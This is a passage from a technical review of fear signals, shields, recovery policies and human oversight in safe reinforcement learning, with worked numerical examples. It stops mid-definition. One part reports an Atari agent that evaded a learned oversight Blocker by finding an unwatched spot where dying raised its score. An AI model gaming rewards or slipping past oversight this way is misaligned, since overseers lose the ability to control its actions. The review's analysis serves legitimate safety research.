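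SAGE uses fear in two ways. During learning, it limits average fear, $\mathbb{E}[F_t] \le F_0$, using an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ in the way already described for constraints on harm. If $F_0$ is 0.1, a car whose fear is at the maximum of 1 for 5% of the time and 0 otherwise meets the limit with an average of 0.05, while a car with a steady fear of 0.11 exceeds it.

The second job is to call for help. If fear exceeds a threshold $\tau_t$, an expert controller takes over for a short while, and the policy later learns to imitate what the expert did. The threshold depends on "curiosity", which here means the distance between the state the networks predicted and the state that actually followed:

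$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

The function $\rho$ turns the curiosity $C_t$ into a number between 0 and 1. With thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, the car keeps control at a fear of 0.4 on a familiar road but hands it over on a road that keeps surprising it. Curiosity makes this agent more cautious, whereas most designers who use the word mean a bonus for exploring. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, balances fear against curiosity in a model for ground vehicles, using a constraint on the policy and a rule for choosing which past experiences to replay.

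In normal traffic, SAGE collided in 4.8% of the scenarios it had trained on and 8.8% of the unseen Waymo scenarios, so some of its caution was specific to its training scenarios. In the dangerous versions of the unseen scenarios, it collided 13.2% of the time, less than half of FNI-RL's rate.

SAGE's expert seriously complicates the comparison with the other agents. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the agents on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched them to another. The performance of SAC and FNI-RL fell immediately, while SAGE's fell less and recovered faster. But SAGE's expert on the second route was a policy already trained on that route, and the other two agents had no such help. The change in SAGE's fear signal is more informative than the difference in performance. Its average fear and the number of takeovers both rose straight after the switch and then declined,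 so the signal did detect that the car was struggling on the new route.

On a small wheeled robot with real obstacles, SAGE reached its goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger, which learns from an expert's interventions without a fear signal, and 47 for SAC. With 80 successes in 80 trials, SAGE's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. None of these experiments tests SAGE with the takeovers but without the fear penalty in learning, or with the penalty but without the takeovers, so they can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of a good teacher.

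### Fear of a state and fear of an action

Rong and colleagues object to FNI-RL for a different reason. They argue that its fear depends on the car's current state and not on what the chosen action will lead to. Suppose braking has a Q-value of 5 and accelerating a Q-value of 6, the state has a fear of 0.4, and fear has a weight of 2. Subtracting the weighted fear gives 4.2 for braking and 5.2 for accelerating, so the car still accelerates. Subtracting the same amount from every action's score can never change which action scores highest. If fear instead depends on the action, with 0.1 for braking and 0.8 for accelerating, the scores become 4.8 and 4.4, and the car brakes.

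The objection is only partly fair. A fear that depends only on the state can still influence the choice of action, because FNI-RL bounds cumulative fear and different actions lead to states with different amounts of fear. Lipton and colleagues' fear model works this way, scoring the state the agent lands in. This influence is delayed, however, because it has to spread backwards through the value estimates, whereas a forecast attached to the action is available immediately.

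Brain-SAD, the system that Rong and colleagues built, imagines a short future for each of several candidate actions. Like SAGE, it computes fear as a weighted sum of predicted collision risk and uncertainty. It then mixes that fear with an ordinary learned estimate of future cost:

$$\Psi(s,a) = \varphi\,Q_{\text{cost}}(s,a) + (1-\varphi)\,F(s,a)$$

The policy must keep the expected value of $\Psi$ below a limit. To find the new action probabilities, the system multiplies each old probability by $\exp\bigl((Q-\lambda\Psi)/\eta\bigr)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The parameter $\eta$ controls how sharply the probabilities change. If braking and accelerating started out equally likely, with $Q-\lambda\Psi$ equal to 4.8 for braking and 4.4 for accelerating, and $\eta = 0.2$, the new probability of braking would be about 88%.

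Brain-SAD uses a second policy for emergencies. It keeps running totals of "nervousness", which grows with fear, and "calmness", which grows as fear falls, and it switches to the emergency policy when nervousness exceeds calmness. Under that policy, the "fear boundary" restricts the car's steering and acceleration and takes account of how hard the car must brake for its most threatening neighbour. The required braking is $v^2/[2(d-d_{\min})]$, where $v$ is the closing speed, $d$ the gap and $d_{\min}$ the smallest acceptable gap. This formula comes from the standard physics of stopping distance and does not depend on a learned fear. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with a gap of 27 metres and a minimum of 2, the required braking is 2 metres per second squared.

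Rong and colleagues removed parts of Brain-SAD one at a time, which makes their paper the most useful of the three driving papers for judging what fear contributes. They ran rounds of 150 simulated episodes and counted the share that ended without a collision, averaging over three rounds. At a crossing where one car turns in suddenly from the side:

- The ordinary policy alone had 4 collisions in 150 episodes. Without $\Psi$ it had about 10. But $\Psi$ contains the ordinary cost estimate as well as the fear, so this shows the value of having some safety cost.
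- The emergency policy alone had 10 collisions. Dropping the braking requirement raised that to 12, and dropping the whole boundary raised it to 27. Most of the benefit therefore came from the other part of the boundary, a fixed limit on steering and acceleration that is the same in every situation.
- The full system had between 3 and 4 collisions. Without the imagined futures that produce the fear signal, it chose between its two policies at random and had 6.

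The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of anticipated fear. It shows that using fear to decide when to switch works better than switching at random, though a simple rule based on distance might also beat random switching.

The table gives success rates, in per cent, from both sets of experiments. Hu and colleagues ran the first two tests, and Rong and colleagues ran the others.

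| Test | FNI-RL | Newer fear-based system | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen Waymo scenarios, normal traffic | 83.8 | 88.4 (SAGE) | 73.4 (TD3) |
| Unseen Waymo scenarios, dangerous traffic | 63.8 | 79.6 (SAGE) | 46.8 (SAC) |
| Crossing with one sudden turn from the side | 96.7 | 97.6 (Brain-SAD) | 97.3 (Iso-Dream++) |
| Busier crossing with two sudden turns | 93.5 | 97.1 (Brain-SAD) | 96.7 (SafeAuto) |
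| Six junctions in a row | 92.2 | 94.0 (Brain-SAD) | 88.9 (SVPG) |

The fear-based systems have a large lead over SAC and TD3, which are general-purpose algorithms, but almost none over methods that have other ways of anticipating trouble. Iso-Dream++ predicts how the parts of a scene outside the car's control will develop, and SafeAuto applies explicit traffic rules. Brain-SAD had fewer collisions than either, but the difference was less than one collision in 150 episodes. It also drove closer to other cars. At the crossing with one sudden turn, its median time to collision was 1.0 seconds, against 1.7 for the best method on that measure, and Rong and colleagues describe its driving as somewhat aggressive.

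### Fear taught from 38 examples

A world model still has to learn what a crash looks like from somewhere. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent fear before it was harmed, roughly as a parent warns a child about a hot stove.

The test was Sidewalk, a simulated world that the agent sees only through a first-person camera. The agent has to reach a goal, and the episode ends if it strays into the street. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal and isn't penalized for entering the street, so entering the street and running out of time earn the same reward.

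The "parent" supplies 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety. In each dangerous example, the agent starts somewhere safe and takes three actions that bring it to the edge of disaster. In each safe example, it takes three actions in some other direction. A neural network with an external memory learns to tell the two apart. It then compares the agent's three most recent views with what it has stored and outputs a probability $p_t$ that the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour. The agent receives a penalty proportional to $p_t$, but only when $p_t$ exceeds a threshold. Sanchez and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25, at which a vague resemblance triggers the penalty, to 0.95, at which only a close match does.

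They compared this behavioural fear with an older version based on a single image, and with PPO without fear. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps, and the averages below cover five runs. The penalty per step is the average penalty divided by the average episode length.

| Agent | Episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Fear penalty per step | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
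| Plain PPO | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-image fear | 61 | 29.6 | 0.49 | 0.000 |
| Behavioural fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Behavioural fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.000 |
| Behavioural fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

None of these agents learned the task. An offline method that starts from a known good policy gets a reward of about 0.77, which Sanchez and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They also say that a higher threshold helps the agent solve the environment. The strictest setting did find the goal more often than the others, but an average reward of 0.001 is very weak evidence for this claim. The experiment does show that the kind of fear matters. Two of the behavioural versions kept the agent alive longer than plain PPO, while the single-image version roughly halved its survival time.

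### When staying alive costs more than dying

The single-image agent failed because its fear signal never fell to zero. Every step therefore carried a penalty, and the agent could stop the penalties by walking into the street. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to a cost of living.

Even a small fear penalty can make dying early the better policy. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per step and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. An agent that reaches the goal at step 30 gets a return of $1 - 30 \times 0.05 = -0.5$, which is lower than the $-0.15$ it would get by dying at step 3. An agent that maximizes its return will therefore learn to die early. With these numbers, walking to the goal is better than dying at step 3 only if the goal is fewer than 23 steps away.

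The obvious repair is a penalty $D$ for dying. If fear costs $f$ per step, the goal is worth $R$ at step $T$, and death would come at step $k$, the agent does better by going to the goal when

$$D > f\,(T-k) - R$$

In the example, this means a penalty of more than $0.05 \times 27 - 1 = 0.35$ for an agent that has learned the route to the goal. An agent that has not yet found the goal may wander for the full 150 steps and lose 7.5, so the penalty must exceed 7.35 for wandering to score higher than dying early. At the single-image agent's average charge of 0.49 per step, even an agent that has learned the route needs a penalty of about 12, where reaching the goal is worth 1.

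Intrinsic fear already includes a penalty of this sort, because it subtracts the full fear factor from the agent's reward when the agent dies. But it also subtracts the fear factor times the fear model's output at each step the agent survives. If that output is 0.1 everywhere, surviving ten steps brings the same total penalty as dying once. Training the fear model on balanced batches tends to make it exaggerate danger, so a background level like this is more likely. In Lipton and colleagues' games, the rewards for staying alive counteracted this background penalty.

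Hu and colleagues tried to rule out the problem by calculation. They gave every crash in SAGE a final value of $-c^*$ and chose $c^*$ so that the best path to a crash would score below the worst safe path. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, fear lies between 0 and 1, and a doomed car crashes within $H$ steps, their formula is

$$c^* = \gamma^{-H}\left(\lambda + \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

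The factor $\gamma^{-H}$ offsets discounting, which would otherwise reduce the penalty for a later crash. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99, $H = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 11.7.

However, the derivation subtracts fear once per trajectory, while the learning rule subtracts it at every step. A safe path that earns nothing and carries a fear of 0.2 throughout accumulates 19.8 in discounted fear. A path with the same level of fear that crashes after ten steps loses about 12.5, including the penalty, so it scores better than the safe one. To cover a whole lifetime of fear, $c^*$ would have to be about 120. The formula doesn't exclude this case, but Hu and colleagues' cars may never meet it, because they earn reward for making progress and $\lambda$ falls whenever average fear is below its limit. Nothing in the driving results suggests that they did.

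### Freezing

Fear penalties can make an agent stand still, and a penalty for dying, however large, doesn't correct this. Suppose the only route to the goal takes 30 steps, and on ten of them the agent is close enough to the street to receive a fear penalty of 0.15 each time. The trip is worth $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. A quiet corner where fear is zero is worth 0, so the agent stays there. Sanchez and colleagues saw something like this at the 0.25 threshold, where in one run the agent headed for a spot with no fear and avoided anything that resembled danger. They compare this behavior to freezing in animals, and the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, in which people treat harmless features of a situation as threatening.

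A designer can get the agent moving by adding a small penalty for each time step. At 0.01 per step, sitting in the corner for 150 steps gives a return of $-1.5$ and the trip now gives $-0.8$, so the agent sets off. But the time penalty also adds to the penalty for staying alive. Dying at step 3 gives a return of $-0.03$, which is better than making the trip, so the designer also needs a death penalty of at least 0.77. The fear, time and death penalties have to be set together, and the right values change with the length of the route.

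SAGE offers some evidence that practice can reduce freezing. When a moving obstacle crossed the wheeled robot's path, the expert usually stopped. The robot's policy copied this at first, but over nine rounds of driving and retraining it learned to pass behind the obstacle instead.

Freezing also makes episode length a poor measure of safety. In Sidewalk, an episode ends when the agent dies, reaches the goal, or runs out of time after 150 steps. An agent that never moved would average the maximum of 150 steps, while one that always reached the goal in 30 steps would average 30, half the average of the single-image agent that had learned to die.

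A longer average episode also doesn't imply fewer deaths. Suppose plain PPO's average of 115 steps came from 35% of episodes ending in death, at step 50 on average, and the rest running to the limit. The behavioural agent's average of 135 could then mean that deaths had fallen to 15% of episodes, or that 35% still ended in death but later, at about step 107 on average. Sanchez and colleagues report no death counts that would distinguish these cases. They advise against using fear conditioning in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead an agent to take unexpected risks.

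Research on people suggests using a threshold that changes. In the simulations in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, agents with a separate fear system learned safely and efficiently when uncertainty determined how much that system could influence their choices. Uncertainty can be estimated simply, with a running average of the size of recent prediction errors. If an agent stays in its corner and encounters no surprises, the average falls, fear loses its influence and the agent starts to explore. The same rule would also reduce the influence of fear on an agent that has avoided disaster for a long time. The agent would still remember the danger, and a surprise would restore the influence of fear, but this would happen too late if the first surprise were the disaster itself.

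## Learning what is dangerous without suffering it

An agent has to experience catastrophes before its fear model can learn from them. In Cart-Pole, even the most successful fearful agents failed a few hundred times, which would be unacceptable on a road, though it is harmless in a game. Saunders and colleagues explain that an agent learning by trial and error, with no model of its world and no prior knowledge, will not avoid a harmful action until it has tried that action or a similar one. To avoid the first disaster, the agent must get a warning from another source.

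| Source of the warning | What the designer needs beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor | Someone who recognises danger in time to stop it | The work takes too long, or the danger looks unfamiliar |
| A simulator | A copy of the world in which harm costs nothing | The real world behaves differently |
| A known model | The chance of each outcome, and a list of forbidden states | The world changes, or has too many states to check |
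| Others' examples | Recordings of failures or narrow escapes | The agent meets a danger unlike the recordings |
| An inborn bias | Starting values or reflexes that favour caution | The agent avoids harmless things |

The agent in Sidewalk, for instance, learned its fear from recorded examples. Most research on safe exploration uses the same sources without mentioning emotion.

### Limits learned by crossing them

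Constrained methods count harm separately from reward and cap its expected total at a limit $d$. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, suggest that this separation suits harms such as severe injury, which no reward should offset. These methods can still start with no warning of what is dangerous.

*Constrained policy optimisation* applies the limit at every update. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the nearby policy with the highest estimated return among those that satisfy

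$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected cost, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy. The average is over the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the update may add at most 5 to the estimated cost. The new policy must stay close to the current one because the estimate is unreliable in states the current policy never reached. The method tries to keep every policy within the limit during training, but a new agent has no estimate of $A_C$ until it has caused some harm.

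An adaptive multiplier is simpler, but it reacts late. By the time the cost has fallen to the limit of 25, the multiplier has been growing for many updates, so the policy becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls, and the cost rises again. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that this oscillation near the limit kept most of the algorithms it tested from settling on a consistently safe policy. A PID controller, a standard engineering tool, can reduce the delay by also responding to the current excess and how fast it is changing.

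*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe methods and plain PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and its final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which six of the methods were safe, and how often each earned the highest reward of any safe method.

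| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 25 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88 | 38 | 25 | 1 |
| PPO with an adaptive multiplier | 88 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 100 | 50 | 88 | 1 |
| P3O, whose penalty grows after violations | 62 | 75 | 75 | 8 |
| FOCOPS, which limits cost and the size of each update | 75 | 88 | 88 | 6 |

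A fixed penalty was as safe as an adaptive multiplier on the easiest tasks but safe a quarter as often on the hardest, presumably because the right penalty differs from task to task. A fear factor is also a fixed penalty, so this result is evidence against using one where the rewards for risk vary.

This standard for "safe" is lenient. Where each step in collision has a cost of 1, a policy could collide on 24 steps of every episode and still meet it. The scores also cover only the finished policy. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025) note in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that constrained methods learn the safety constraints over the course of training, so an agent can break them many times along the way.

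### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced two designs. In one, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions. In the other, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces only unsafe actions. Suppose the cleaning robot at cell B has a shield that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of breaking the vase. In the shield's model, the chance of a slip is 10%, so the robot takes the dry detour on its first visit, without having broken a vase.

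*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) proves that its shield keeps an agent within its safety limit both during and after training, provided the designer knows the part of the world's behaviour that matters for safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter that blocks unsafe actions eventually performs as well as one trained directly under the same hard constraints, if the filter is sufficiently permissive. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the filtered agents performed as well as or better than those trained with constrained methods.

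But a shield whose model gives a 2% chance of slipping will let the robot take the slippery step every time. Designers who lack a model can have the agent learn one. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), a shield uses a learned model to predict where each action leads, and blocks those that lead somewhere unsafe. This reduced unsafe behaviour in training, but without the formal guarantee of safety. *ProSh* (2025), which describes another shield for agents without a model, says safety during training depends on what the agent already knows about its environment.

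### Recovery policies

Blocking an action leaves open what the agent should do instead. A *recovery policy* is a second policy whose only job is to get out of trouble. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, combine one with a learned forecast of danger:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\bigr]$$

The cost $c$ is 1 if the step violates a safety rule and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.95$, a violation that is certain to happen three steps later gives a risk of about 0.86. This forecast is effectively a fear model. Intrinsic fear subtracts its forecast from the agent's reward, whereas SEVI hands control to the recovery policy whenever the risk exceeds one threshold or the network's uncertainty exceeds another. SAGE instead adds risk and uncertainty together, so low risk can make up for high uncertainty.

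Shithil and Liu counted unsafe events during training on two simulated tasks and one with a real robot arm. SERL is a robot learning system and, like SAC, has no safety mechanism.

| Method | Pull a block from a stack | Fit a nut on a peg | Plug in a USB connector (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 298 | 467 | 49 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 281 | 410 | 37 |
| SERL | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Recovery triggered by risk alone | 220 | 358 | 35 |
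| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

The penalty reduced SAC's unsafe events by 6% on the block task, 12% on the nut task and 24% on the USB task. SEVI, which uses SERL to learn the task, had 43%, 31% and 73% fewer unsafe events than SERL alone, and its final policies succeeded most often on all three tasks. When Shithil and Liu removed only the uncertainty trigger, SEVI's unsafe events rose to 234, 360 and 32. Stepping in when the forecast was unreliable therefore accounted for about 69%, 36% and 41% of SEVI's advantage over SERL.

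Training the forecast required recorded failures as well as examples of operators steering the robots from near-failure back to safety, 150 for each simulated task and 200 for the real one. The forecast was much weaker outside its training conditions. After changes to the set-up, it caught 57% of unsafe runs on the USB task and 48% on the nut task.

Recovery also complicates learning, because the agent proposes one action and the robot carries out another. Recovery RL, an earlier method, relabels the data as if the robot had carried out the agent's proposal. An agent trained this way may never learn that its proposals were dangerous, and would then be unsafe without the recovery policy. An alternative is to add a fixed penalty of 1 whenever the recovery policy takes over. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares such rules in simulation. It assumes a recovery controller is already available, and one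 of its test settings uses a recovery policy that often fails.

### A person who says no

Saunders and colleagues tried to train agents to play Atari games without a single catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for each attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it was more likely to block a safe action than to miss a dangerous one.

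In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple, the agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every attempt at a catastrophe by agents it had not trained on, including one previously rewarded for causing them. An agent that was penalized but never blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

The Blocker eventually failed in the third game, Road Runner. The player flees from a coyote, and Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment sends the player back through part of that level, where points are easier to earn than on the next, so an agent can raise its score by getting itself killed. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another: it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand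 corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker apparently did not detect the danger in that unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

Retraining the Blocker after 20 minutes of correcting mislabelled frames cut the rate to 0.0001 deaths per frame, one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight. The agent could defeat the Blocker without understanding it, because random exploration found a gap and the reward for dying reinforced the actions that exploited it.

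The cost in human time is a further obstacle. It is the time per decision, multiplied by the number of catastrophic examples needed and by the number of frames watched for each example. In Pong this came to

$$0.8\ \text{seconds} \times 120 \times 166 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

A new agent attempts catastrophes often. Once it has learned to avoid them, it attempts one only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. A person can therefore train the Blocker in far less time with a new agent than with one that already avoids catastrophes. The games were also easy in one respect, because a single move at the last moment could always avert the catastrophe.

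### Catastrophes that only a judge sees

In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a general setting in which an agent might learn without suffering a catastrophe. The agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of its observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can classify any transcript as catastrophic or not, including an invented one, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. The agent cannot consult the oracle while acting, and one real catastrophe counts as complete failure. Christiano judges an algorithm by its chance of such a failure and by the reward it earns otherwise.

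A training algorithm that could ask the oracle unlimited questions could solve the problem simply. Before each episode, it would search every possible environment for one in which the agent would produce a catastrophic transcript, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search found nothing. This process ends if the learner is competent, but the search is far too large to run, because ten possible observations at each of 20 steps already give $10^{20}$ sequences.

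As a practical substitute, Christiano proposed an adversary that controls the environment and is rewarded for provoking a catastrophe. The agent may start a real episode only after surviving $N$ games in a row against it. This would also help with forgetting, because the adversary can rediscover an old danger before the agent meets it in reality. But an adversary that succeeds in 1% of games has about a 37% chance of failing 100 in a row, so surviving 100 games is only modest evidence of safety. Christiano did not expect adversarial training to be enough on its own.

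The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The oracle must therefore judge whether the agent made a disastrous decision, given observations it could plausibly have met. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, an environment could produce the bad outcome regardless of the agent's actions. The second assumption is that the oracle's judgments are correct. A capable system may do catastrophic things that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent in training.

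### A shield called fear

Shields and simulators can both become less reliable if the world stops matching the model. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) points out that earlier methods for moving a safe agent out of a training environment assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a shield should become more cautious when its predictions fail, as people do in unfamiliar surroundings. *Towards robust shielded reinforcement learning through adaptive constraints and exploration* (2025) is the journal version.

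The shield predicts the next state, $s^{\text{pred}}_t$, and compares it with the state $s_t$ that actually follows. The difference sets the width of the fear field:

$$\delta = \bigl|\,s_t - s^{\text{pred}}_t\,\bigr|$$

The shield then blocks moves to any cell within distance $\delta$ of an unsafe one. Meanwhile, it collects 1,000 new moves and retrains its model. It removes the field after 800 correct predictions in a row.

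In the test, a robot crossed a grid of 100 cells, 16 of them holes. After 350 episodes the floor became slippery, and every move carried the robot one cell too far. The first slip gives $\delta = 1$. If there is a hole two cells ahead, the outdated model predicts that a step will end safely in the cell before the hole. That cell is now inside the field, so the shield blocks the step, which would have ended in the hole.

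Over 50 trials, the share of unsafe states was 0.77% for plain Q-learning, 0.0156% with a shield and 0.0018% with the fear field added. The last comparison is unusually clean because the two agents differed only in the field and a small penalty for entering it. However, the field has no width until a prediction fails, so it can't stop the first slip from ending in a hole. The field also slowed learning. A field one cell wide around 16 holes can cover as many as 64 of the 84 safe cells, which forces the robot to find a new route. In two trials, the robot never recovered after the floor returned to normal.

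The algorithm of Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues is a safety margin that grows with prediction error, and its name adds nothing to it. They did not test a fixed-width margin, which would have shown whether the robot benefited from adapting the margin or just from staying further from the holes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem without using the name. Its shield infers hidden properties such as friction from recent moves and adjusts to them.

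### Pavlovian fear

Animals have warnings that they did not learn. Mahajan and Seymour describe the fear of novelty as a pessimistic starting value, which protects an animal before it has any experience and becomes a burden if it never adjusts. *Pavlovian* fear is a learned expectation of harm that triggers a built-in response such as withdrawal, whether or not withdrawing is the best thing to do. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues gave simulated agents a fear system of this kind alongside ordinary reward learning. The agent scores each action as

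$$(1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,P(s,a)$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the push towards withdrawal, which grows with the pain expected in state $s$, and $\omega$ is the influence of fear.

In a grid with a goal worth 1 and painful cells worth −0.1, an influence of 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agent take more steps to learn. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it wandered around avoiding pain and failed to find the goal. The best compromise was an influence that rose and fell with recent surprise, which was almost as safe as a fixed 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. It settled at 0.42 rather than zero because one move in ten went astray, which kept surprising the agent however much it learned.

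Caution can also permanently reduce the reward an agent earns. In a T-shaped maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1 behind at least 0.5 worth of pain. After discounting, the painful arm was slightly better, and an agent without fear chose each about equally often. A strong fixed fear kept the agent from discovering how good the larger reward was, so it settled for the small one. This is the intended result if the designer regards the pain as serious damage, but a mistake if the pain is only a penalty to weigh against the reward. People can show the same rigidity. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, participants were still giving up rewards to avoid a feared signal at the end of 324 trials in which nothing bad had happened.

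There is limited evidence that people adjust their fear as the model predicts. In a virtual reality experiment, 28 volunteers chose whether to touch or withdraw from jellyfish that could give them electric shocks. Direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, though a model with adjustable fear fitted the data better than one with constant fear.

Even in the simulations, only the withdrawal response was inborn. The agent still had to enter a painful cell to learn that it was painful, so this kind of fear does more to prevent repeated harm than initial harm.

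### What a fear term adds

Fear models and the forecasts in recovery methods predict much the same thing. The larger difference is in how the agent uses the prediction. When Saunders and colleagues penalized the agent without blocking its actions, the catastrophes continued. In Shithil and Liu's tests, a penalty prevented far fewer unsafe events than a recovery policy did. Neither experiment used a model explicitly called a fear model. Hsu and colleagues compared intrinsic fear with an adaptive multiplier and got mixed results, but the two methods ran on different learning algorithms.

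If a designer can block dangerous actions using a usable forecast and a safe alternative action, also subtracting the forecast from the reward adds little protection, because an agent can outweigh a penalty by earning enough reward but can get past a block only where the forecast is wrong. The penalty may still help the agent learn to propose fewer dangerous actions, which matters if the block is later removed. A fear penalty makes more sense when no safe action is available, as when a car is already sliding, because the agent then has to learn to avoid such situations well in advance.

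Another advantage of a separate fear system, according to Mahajan, Seymour and colleagues, is that later rewards cannot erase its memory of punishment. They concede that an ordinary learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave the same way. A separate memory does address the forgetting seen in Lipton and colleagues' plain agents, but it doesn't have to take the form of fear. The Blocker in Pong had finished its training before it took over, so nothing the agent learned afterwards could change what the Blocker blocked.

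## Aversion to risk as a change in what is maximised

Someone has to decide which events count as catastrophes before a fear model can predict them or a shield or recovery policy can work. A risk-averse agent doesn't need a list of catastrophes. It ranks policies by their distributions of returns, meaning every return a policy can produce and the probability of each, and gives low returns more weight than their probabilities alone would.

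*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) instead defines risk as the probability of entering an error state, which is close to what a fear model predicts.

A risk-averse cleaning robot avoids the slippery step because that step sometimes leads to a low return. If a flat battery reduced its reward, the robot would also avoid a route that sometimes drained its battery, even if nobody had thought of that danger. But risk aversion can't protect a vase that the designer left out of the reward, whereas a fear model can if someone supplies labelled examples, as Sanchez and colleagues did for the street in Sidewalk.

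### One choice under five criteria

Suppose a cautious policy always returns 8. A bold policy returns 10 in 98% of episodes and −50 in the other 2%. The bold policy's mean return is $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 = 8.8$, so an ordinary agent chooses it.

The *worst-case criterion* ranks each policy by the lowest return it could produce. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, presented a form of Q-learning for this purpose. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes its update as

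$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\bigl\{\,Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr\}$$

The estimate can only fall, so when values are stored in a table, no number of safe episodes can erase a bad one. If a single faulty sensor reading lowered the estimate, that error would also be permanent. The criterion ignores probability, so it would score the bold policy at −50 even if the disaster were a one-in-a-billion event. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the criterion typically too restrictive. Minimax regret, covered in the next section, is a related criterion.

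A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, giving $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$. The bold policy's variance is about 70.6, so any $\lambda$ above 0.0113 makes the agent choose the cautious policy. But as Mahajan and Seymour point out, variance treats returns above the mean the same as returns below it. A lucky policy that returns 8 in 98% of episodes and 68 in the rest has the same variance as the bold policy. It never does worse than the cautious policy, yet with $\lambda = 0.02$ it scores 7.8, below the cautious policy's 8.

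*Exponential utility* scores a policy by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta G}\bigr]$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. For small $\beta$ this is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. It ignores no outcome, but the weight on a loss grows exponentially with its size, so one rare, very large loss can determine the whole score. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* adds a practical objection, that there is no obvious way to build a model-free learning algorithm for it.

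*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The exact definition, which also works when many outcomes have the same return, is

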